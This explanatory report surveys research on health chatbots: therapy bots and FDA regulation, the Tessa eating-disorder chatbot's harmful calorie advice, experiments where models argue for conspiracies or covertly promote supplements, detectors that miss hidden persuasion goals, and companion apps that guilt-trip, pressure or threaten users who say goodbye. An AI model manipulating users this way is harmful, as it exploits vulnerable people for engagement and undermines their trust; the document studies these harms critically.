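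The alliance matters because therapy involves doing unpleasant things. A patient who is afraid of crowds has to stand in one, and is more likely to do it for someone they trust. Heinz imagines a chatbot that accompanies the patient on such exercises between sessions with a human therapist, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). In the student trial, people who felt a stronger alliance used the AI platform more, and greater use was linked to improvement.

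A companion app can use the same warmth to keep a customer. A lonely man might message a chatbot because he is dreading a colleague's party the next day. A therapy chatbot can use his trust to get him to go for half an hour. A companion chatbot can tell him, just as kindly, that he needn't go and that they could spend the evening together. He would probably feel understood by both, and might well rate the companion higher. As with the coach that earned its reward from minutes on screen, the difference is what the maker gains from the conversation. Successful therapy leaves the man no longer needing the chatbot, and a subscription business loses money each time that happens.

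Jacobson acknowledged to the FDA's advisers that a bond is to be expected, but argued that a well-designed system should direct it towards treatment instead of companionship. Therabot also continually reminds users that it is a tool. Tom Maddox, one of the advisers, doubted that reminders were enough and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, had seen patients form one-sided relationships with AI tools that undermined their plans to see more people. This suggests that a practical way to check any therapy chatbot is to track whether its users spend more time with other people over the weeks. Hours of use don't measure this, because six hours with Therabot might reflect either good treatment or the start of a habit.

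### Tessa, a helpline chatbot that changed after its trial

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows how a chatbot can do harm without manipulating anyone. It was created in 2018 and later offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The original version was rule-based, so it could only send replies that people had written in advance. One of the researchers who studied it said they had chosen this design because AI was not ready for these patients, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2023). NEDA's chief executive said the rule-based version had gone through a randomised trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

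In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. This allowed Tessa to write replies that no expert had seen. Cass told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would have refused.

In spring 2023, after its helpline workers had voted to unionise, NEDA announced that it would close the helpline and rely on Tessa. Users then began to publish the advice Tessa had given them. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that Tessa recommended counting calories and aiming for a deficit of up to 1,000 calories a day, and suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA withdrew the chatbot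 less than a week after announcing the plan. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice.

Much of this advice resembles what a diabetes prevention programme routinely gives its members. It was dangerous because of who was asking, and the generative feature evidently did not adjust for that. The trial with 700 women could not have revealed the problem, because the software it tested could not have written those replies. Evidence about a chatbot applies only to the version tested, and a supplier can replace that version overnight without changing the chatbot's name.

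### Where the FDA stands

The FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but the designation does not guarantee approval.

The agency put the question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. It described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas. The committee wanted trials that compared the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list, measured patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms, and counted the emergencies the software missed. It also wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision. Members were much more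 worried about selling the product without a prescription, especially if it also diagnosed users, and they wanted a higher standard of evidence for anyone aged 21 or under.

The speakers disagreed about how to regulate software that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, warned during the public hearing that evaluating such systems is nearly impossible, particularly for an agency short of staff. Later in the meeting, Jacobson proposed that developers continually test their own systems while the FDA audits the process. The Tessa case lends some support to both views, since the upgrade needed testing and the charity whose name was on the product says it did not know about the upgrade.

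Since the meeting the FDA has moved slowly. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker kept by an app company, lists guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments as still "under construction". TEMPO, a pilot scheme for digital health devices, covers depression and anxiety but requires that patients also be in outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices (FDA, 2026), which drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the paper's central idea as rating a device by how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. A therapy chatbot that works alone with suicidal patients would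 presumably score high on both. The agency is also considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (PYMNTS, 2026).

All of this applies only to products that count as medical devices, which depends largely on what the maker claims. Under guidance the FDA revised in January 2026, an app that promises to help with stress can count as a low-risk wellness product, but one that promises to help treat an anxiety disorder cannot. Two apps could therefore have the same conversation with a user, and only one would need the FDA's permission. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that this arrangement works and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Zuckerman objected that a vulnerable person can pass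 quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The app would still be labelled a wellness product when that happens. There is a separate dispute over whether companion apps should also need approval.

### The case for access and the problem of supervision

The strongest reason to want therapy chatbots is the shortage of therapists. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who gave 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks a year would need more than ten years to give each of those patients eight sessions. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that waits for mental health services average over three months, and that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, and for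 people in that position even half of the measured effect would be worth having.

The trial cannot show that people would get the same benefit from an app they download and use without supervision. Staff read participants' conversations and were ready to phone them, which may have made participants feel safer or try harder. Heinz said when the results came out that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Kuta and colleagues did rely on automated safeguards and recorded no adverse events, but their 104 chatbot users were not in psychiatric care and took part for three weeks. Zero events among 104 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

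Keeping the supervisors would reduce the savings but not eliminate them. If Therabot replied once to each of its users' 26,000 messages, and a trained reader needed ten seconds per message, checking all 52,000 messages and replies would have taken about 145 hours. Dartmouth says the average user spent the equivalent of eight therapy sessions with the app, or about 800 sessions across all users. So a supervised chatbot might let the same staff help several times as many people, though someone would have to be on duty overnight. A company that dropped the supervisors could serve millions at almost no extra cost, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to drop them. The FDA's advisers suggested that before a device works alone, trials should show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. Neither the Dartmouth trial nor Kuta and colleagues' trial made that comparison.

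## Chatbots that change health beliefs and personal decisions

Therabot's users spent weeks with a program built for treatment, but a few minutes with a general-purpose chatbot can also change what people believe about their health, and sometimes what they do about it. A new belief may lead to an intention, then an action, then better or worse health, but some people stop at each step. A parent may come to accept that a vaccine is safe and intend to book an appointment, but never do so. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only belief or intention, often within minutes of the conversation, so it is hard to infer much about health from them.

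### Arguing people out of false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in *Science*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The theories ranged from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to COVID-19. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about as large two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and facts would do little to change them.

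The experiments measured only beliefs. Someone who becomes less sure that drug companies invented the pandemic may still not get a booster. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing, when a chatbot presumably has less settled evidence to draw on. Health rumours often spread at this early stage of an outbreak.

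### Trials on vaccination

Vaccination is a better test because researchers can count who gets the vaccine. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers, and the vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers linked to the virus, but many parents delay or refuse it. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children were eligible but, as far as the parents knew, unvaccinated. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

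The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One saw no message, and another read about 600 words of government health material on the vaccine. The other two spent at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information about each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in its usual style, and the other kept to three short sentences per message. The table shows how much the health material and each version of the chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations, compared with no message.

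| When measured | Government material | Chatbot, usual style | Chatbot, short messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| After 15 days | Still raised | No clear effect | Still raised |
| After 45 days | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to drop out. Of these 648 parents, 72 (11%) opened the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with 9 of the 325 (3%) assigned to the government material.

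By day 45, neither the chatbots nor the material had detectably increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination. The trial could have missed a useful effect. About 9% of the parents who answered at that point reported a vaccination, and with groups of this size, an intervention would have had to roughly double that rate to have a good chance of being detected. Sehgal and colleagues also describe a US trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot increased parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a government brochure did. But parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they reported their intentions in the same sitting.

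Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly divided 180 middle-school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China, into two equal groups. For two weeks, they offered the parents of girls in one group a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. Parents in the other group got whatever vaccine promotion was already going on locally.

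| Result after two weeks | Offered the chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to vaccinate (before the trial) | 70.9% (74.3%) | 68.1% (72.1%) |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked a vaccination | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Sehgal and colleagues changed intentions but detected no change in vaccination. In China, bookings and vaccinations rose but willingness did not. The difference may be because most of the Chinese parents were willing from the start, so a chatbot that told them where to go, what the vaccine cost and how to book could help them do what they already wanted to do. Time spent talking doesn't explain the difference, since the typical Chinese parent logged in once and the median session lasted just under three minutes.

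The research team sent parents the chatbot's link every four days, and the usual-care group got no such reminders, so ordinary text messages might have achieved part of the chatbot's effect. Usual care is also easier to outperform than a good leaflet. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but parents reported the bookings themselves, and only 18 girls in the trial got the vaccine within the two weeks. Families had to pay for it, and the version most parents preferred was scarce, with waits of six months or more.

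Neither trial followed the children long enough to count infections, let alone cancers. This matters less than it usually would, because other research has already established what the vaccine prevents. A confirmed vaccination is therefore close to a health outcome, but a stated intention is not. In another experiment that Sehgal and colleagues summarise, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test for bowel cancer at home but did not affect their intention to have a colonoscopy, so conversation seems to help most when the next step is easy.

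### When the chatbot argues for the wrong side

Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that when researchers told a model to argue for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as belief fell when the model argued against one. In one conversation, the standard version of GPT-4o, with its safety measures in place, made a hesitant participant nearly certain about "chemtrails", the false idea that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the public. A correction afterwards brought the belief below its starting level.

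The two effects had similar averages but different spreads. Arguing against a false theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. Arguing for one mostly produced small increases in belief, which left many people thinking the theory might have some truth to it. Even a slight doubt about a vaccine could lower coverage if it spread to millions of parents.

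Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested health decisions directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The 3,189 people in the health experiments believed they were trying out a health platform. They chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as a concern and read about two invented supplements for it. One was described as faster or stronger but with a greater or less certain risk of side effects, and the other as gentler and slower. The stronger sleep pill, for example, was said to work within 20 minutes but leave 30% of users groggy the next morning.

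A third of the participants then turned over cards with invented customer reviews that favoured one of the supplements. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one supplement and instructions not to deceive. The last third talked to the same model, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a small bonus payment for a trial supply.

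| Response | Review cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement (those who had leaned the other way) | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became much surer of it (those who were neutral or already leaned towards it) | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Agreed to consult a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up money for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

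Manipulation changed which supplement people preferred but had no detectable effect on whether they paid for it. The AI with only a covert goal did slightly worse than the cards. In finance, by contrast, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative AI staked their bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who saw cards.

Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results in health. The model's safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its script, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other experiments. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because people trust reviews from other customers. Neither explanation is very reassuring, since another developer's model may have weaker safety training and criminals can choose which model they use. Participants were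 also choosing between made-up pills with only a few dollars at stake. A person in pain who is looking at a real product, with their payment details already saved, might be easier to persuade.

Across the experiments, the researchers often found no difference in persuasion between the AI told to manipulate people and the one given only a covert goal. Health was an exception. Among people who had leaned the other way, the AI told to manipulate persuaded 55%, and the other persuaded 41%. Nobody has shown which tactics or false claims account for this difference. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 9% of replies from the other. In those conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and casting doubt on other sources of information was associated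 with more.

Hidden motives are hard to police by reading transcripts. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, including on health. In some conversations the model had a secret aim, such as persuading someone who asked about the effectiveness of mental health apps that paid tools are better than free ones. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive quality did not track how much people's beliefs changed. A company that scans its chatbot's replies for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore find no problem in conversations that had changed people's minds considerably.

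### Facts, training and personal data

The largest study of what makes these systems persuasive concerns politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue added up to 27%. Both worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims during the conversation. Making the model larger or giving it personal data about the listener had less effect.

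The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model pushed to make more claims uses up the well-supported ones first. For example, if a chatbot makes 10 claims in a conversation and 90% are true, the listener hears one falsehood. If training raises the number to 25 claims and accuracy falls to 80%, the listener hears five. The listener may still find the second conversation more convincing, because people tend to treat fluency and detail as signs of expertise (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, *Can AI persuade us?*).

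Well-meaning users of the technology face this problem too. A health agency that trained a chatbot to maximise parents' intention to vaccinate would be rewarding it for persuasion, as the invented AI coach was rewarded for steps, and the chatbot might become less accurate in the same way. A parent who caught one false claim about side effects could reasonably stop believing the chatbot's other claims.

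The HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues loosely fits the idea that information matters. The chatbot wrote about 820 words per parent in its usual style and about 370 in the version with short messages, and the usual style had the larger immediate effect. But the two versions also differed in style, and the government material did at least as well with about 600 words. Parents whose exchanges focused more on empathy had lower intentions to vaccinate, perhaps because the chatbot expressed more sympathy to the most reluctant parents.

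Studies disagree on whether personal data makes chatbots more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions online against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants who debated a person without them. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human opponents, and having them did not make human opponents more persuasive.

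The format may explain part of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for many facts and may have made a well-chosen angle more valuable. In the HPV trial, the chatbots had access to each parent's main objection but still did not outperform a general leaflet. A chatbot can also gather far more than six facts about a person over months of conversation, so the small effects in some studies may be underestimates.

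### Following a chatbot's advice

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their lives want advice, and the chatbot has not been instructed to persuade them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people follow this advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers varied whether the chatbot had safety instructions, whether it gave specific suggestions and whether it knew personal details about the user.

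Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also tended to make suggestions in conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed them. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other variations made a clear difference. People whose conversations were more flattering were also more likely to say they had followed the advice, though the researchers did not deliberately vary flattery.

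These rates do not show how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. Someone who already meant to go to bed earlier could truthfully say they had followed GPT-4o's advice to do so. The trial had no group that got advice from a friend, a doctor or a website, so it cannot show whether people defer to AI more than to other sources. Nobody checked the participants' reports, and participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

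More worryingly, 62% of people with the most severe problems still said they had followed the advice. The rate also stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice, as judged by an AI grader on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. The researchers had told all participants to treat the advice with caution. However, few of the problems were grave and the participants were not patients, so it is unclear whether someone would as readily follow a chatbot's advice about stopping a heart medicine.

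Very little of the advice was dangerous. A filter checked every reply before participants saw it and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and found that 22 people, or just under 1%, would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, if a million people each had one such conversation without a filter, about 9,600 would see one. If they acted on harmful advice as often as participants acted on the rest, about 7,200 would follow it. The second figure is a guess, because the filter kept anyone in the trial from seeing harmful advice.

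Following the advice did not measurably improve people's wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to make a change.

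The advice also did not leave people measurably worse off in the longer run. By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants had moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or had clearly worsened on those scales, but the rates were similar in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies.

This trial's evidence on health is limited to participants' reports of what they did and their ratings of their own wellbeing. Nobody measured blood pressure, sleep or visits to a doctor. A report of having followed the advice can't stand in for a health outcome the way a confirmed vaccination can, because the advice differed from person to person and no earlier research has established the effects of following it.

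The effects of a single conversation may also differ from those of repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another group's had access to their answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

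Most of the changes appeared in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, judged it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made no difference to how close they felt, and on the first day people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the instructions to personalise replies may have been enough to put people off.

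By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Their comfort with asking people had fallen, except among those whose chatbot knew their questionnaire answers. If this carried over into daily life, people could take longer to show a lump to a doctor or tell a friend that they are not coping. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the drop might partly reflect five days of answering questions about whom to ask for advice. It also measured only how comfortable people said they felt, not whether they spoke to their friends or doctors less.

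## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

The companies behind companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI generally earn more when people keep using the apps, so they have a reason to hold on to users who would like to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye. A goodbye makes the user's wish to leave explicit, whereas in most disputes about manipulation someone has to guess what the person wanted.

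### The audit of farewells

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, using a new account or conversation each time. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
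|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

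The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. News reports usually give the average for these five apps, 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The researchers had predicted that it would not manipulate users, and it produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

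Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can accept a goodbye, but a single app isn't enough to establish why. Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation, but it doesn't account for the differences among the other five apps. PolyBuzz and Chai both carried advertisements, yet their rates of discouraging users from leaving were 59% and 13.5%.

### How often a user might meet such a message

Many people close an app without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three other collections of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. They found one in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, 11.8% in an earlier experiment on loneliness and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If 37.4% of those goodbyes had drawn a manipulative reply, the share of conversations containing one would be between

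0.115 × 0.374 ≈ 4.3% and 0.232 × 0.374 ≈ 8.7%.

Someone who has one conversation a day would then meet such a message every 12 to 23 days.

This is only a rough guide, because none of the three collections comes from the five apps that manipulated users, and one comes from the app that never did. The 37.4% figure also weights each app equally, regardless of how many users it has, and real people may get different replies than GPT-4o did.

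Exposure also varies widely around the average. Users said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and did so in more than half of the longest ones. A heavy PolyBuzz user might therefore get a manipulative reply to a goodbye in about 30% of conversations (0.5 × 0.59), and a casual Chai user in fewer than 2% (0.115 × 0.135). If these messages do harm, they probably harm heavy users most.

### What the messages do

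The researchers then ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a polite farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

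| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The widely repeated claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" refers to an increase from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The same tactic added 82 seconds to the time users stayed.

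Part of this increase may have little to do with emotion. Participants who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write back, while the polite farewell called for no reply. A harmless question, such as whether to talk again tomorrow, would have been a fairer comparison than the farewell. The participants had also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

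Participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger accounted for some of the additional messages under every tactic but not for the additional time, which suggests that people sent quick retorts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, sometimes offering to come back later. A separate experiment with 1,160 people found that the fear-of-missing-out message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

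The dispute over guilt trips depends on whether pressure still works on people who notice it. People whom Jessie "grabbed" stayed four times as long on average as people who got a polite goodbye, even though some of them clearly noticed the pressure and one asked whether it was a threat. Noticing seems to have given them little protection at the time, although the ratings in the last experiment suggest that it could lead people to abandon the app later.

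The fear-of-missing-out message kept people longest and did not increase their intent to quit. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data qualify this slightly. Readers rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they did not hold it against the company.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

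Jessie's users had known their companion for at most 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were 18 to 25 years old. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chat histories.

One woman decided to delete Replika after finishing an exam, and the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another told her Character.AI companion that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying such a relationship again. A third had an AI boyfriend that "blocked" her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

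Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product at the user's expense. Older dark patterns often rely on inattention, as when a shopper fails to notice an extra item in the basket. Relationship-based patterns use habits that serve people well with friends and partners, such as reassuring someone who is upset or making up after a quarrel, so users can hardly protect themselves by paying closer attention.

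In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues list seven such patterns, based on these interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. Chatbots picked arguments, discouraged other relationships, manufactured intimacy, coaxed users to continue, asked for care, validated users excessively and made them doubt their own judgement. When one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, the chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. The list also covers general-purpose chatbots that end an answer by offering to do more. This seems a much weaker example, because the offer is often useful and easy to ignore.

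The interviews show that these things happen but not how often. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people because they had posted publicly about their companions, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. Some participants were satisfied, including one man who said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. The paper describes the apps as "designed" to hold on to users, but the researchers saw what the chatbots wrote, not what the companies had planned.

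### What longer use is worth to a company

A company that shows adverts earns money each time someone sees one. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps by hand, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and found substantial dark patterns in all of them. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert whenever the user opened a chat, and when the user closed a chat, a pop-up suggested similar characters to talk to.

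In-app purchases depend on users wanting something they have run out of or cannot yet have. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes how Replika gives people rewards for logging in every day, which they can spend on clothes or furniture for their companion. It also cites a user who received blurred "romantic selfies" from Replika but could not view them. The chatbot suggested that the two of them might upgrade to the paid version together one day, using the fear of missing out to encourage a purchase.

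Subscriptions work differently, because a long chat brings in no extra money and costs the company computing power. What matters is how many months people stay. If a fixed share of subscribers quits each month, the average subscriber brings in

monthly price ÷ share who quit each month.

A subscriber paying $10 a month brings in an average of $50 in total if 20% of subscribers quit each month, and $100 if 10% do. A subscription company therefore gains more from users' attachment than from long sessions, and has a financial reason to avoid messages that make people want to quit.

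Judging by the experiments' figures, customers' displeasure would discourage restraint and emotional neglect, which they dislike, but not the fear-of-missing-out message. Companies routinely show different versions of a feature to different users and keep the one that performs best. A company that tested replies to goodbyes this way would probably drop the arm-grabbing and keep "one more thing", much as the invented exercise coach settled on shaming its users.

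### Designed, or learned from fiction?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these messages or the models learned them in training. Some of the messages read like fiction. Grabbing someone by the arm is the kind of action people write into online role-play, and a model trained on stories in which lovers protest at parting may write the same kind of scene. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character from a book who had a mental illness.

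In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that models can behave this way without a companion company's involvement. They gave ten general-purpose models a short description of a companion to play, while another model posed as the user and tried to elicit harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. The models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. Little can be inferred about ordinary use from these rates, because the simulated user was trying to elicit harm and the test also covered other harms, such as hate speech.

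The differences between models matter more for deciding who is responsible. After seven exchanges, the failure rate ranged from about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58% for Qwen3-32B, so a company's choice of model determines much of how its app behaves. Joshi and colleagues similarly accept that dark patterns can emerge without any intent to deceive, but they take the differences between platforms as a sign that design choices are often responsible. A middle possibility is that a model learns to discourage users from leaving because doing so increases engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that either a training algorithm or a human designer may optimise for engagement.

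The origin of the manipulative wording affects how much blame a company deserves, but it matters less for prevention. Any company can repeat the audit on its own app by sending a few hundred goodbye messages and reading the replies. A company that finds manipulation and leaves the replies unchanged has chosen to keep it, wherever the wording came from.

OpenAI's ChatGPT now sometimes suggests a break during a long session. Joshi and colleagues point out that the suggestion comes with a large black button labelled "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful".

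### From longer chats to worse health

The farewell study measured time, messages and opinions, but not health. An extra 82 seconds every two or three weeks is trivial. The messages would damage health by prolonging use only if they appreciably increased people's total use and the added use was bad for them.

Evidence on whether companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a chatbot or play word games every day. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. This counts against the idea, at least for people who had not sought out a chatbot.

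In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This could be a selection effect, because people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send or attract such messages.

It is also uncertain whether staying longer harms users. Earlier work by De Freitas found that AI companions can reduce loneliness, so some users might benefit from staying longer. Trials that follow people for weeks are a better test of this than measurements taken when they say goodbye.

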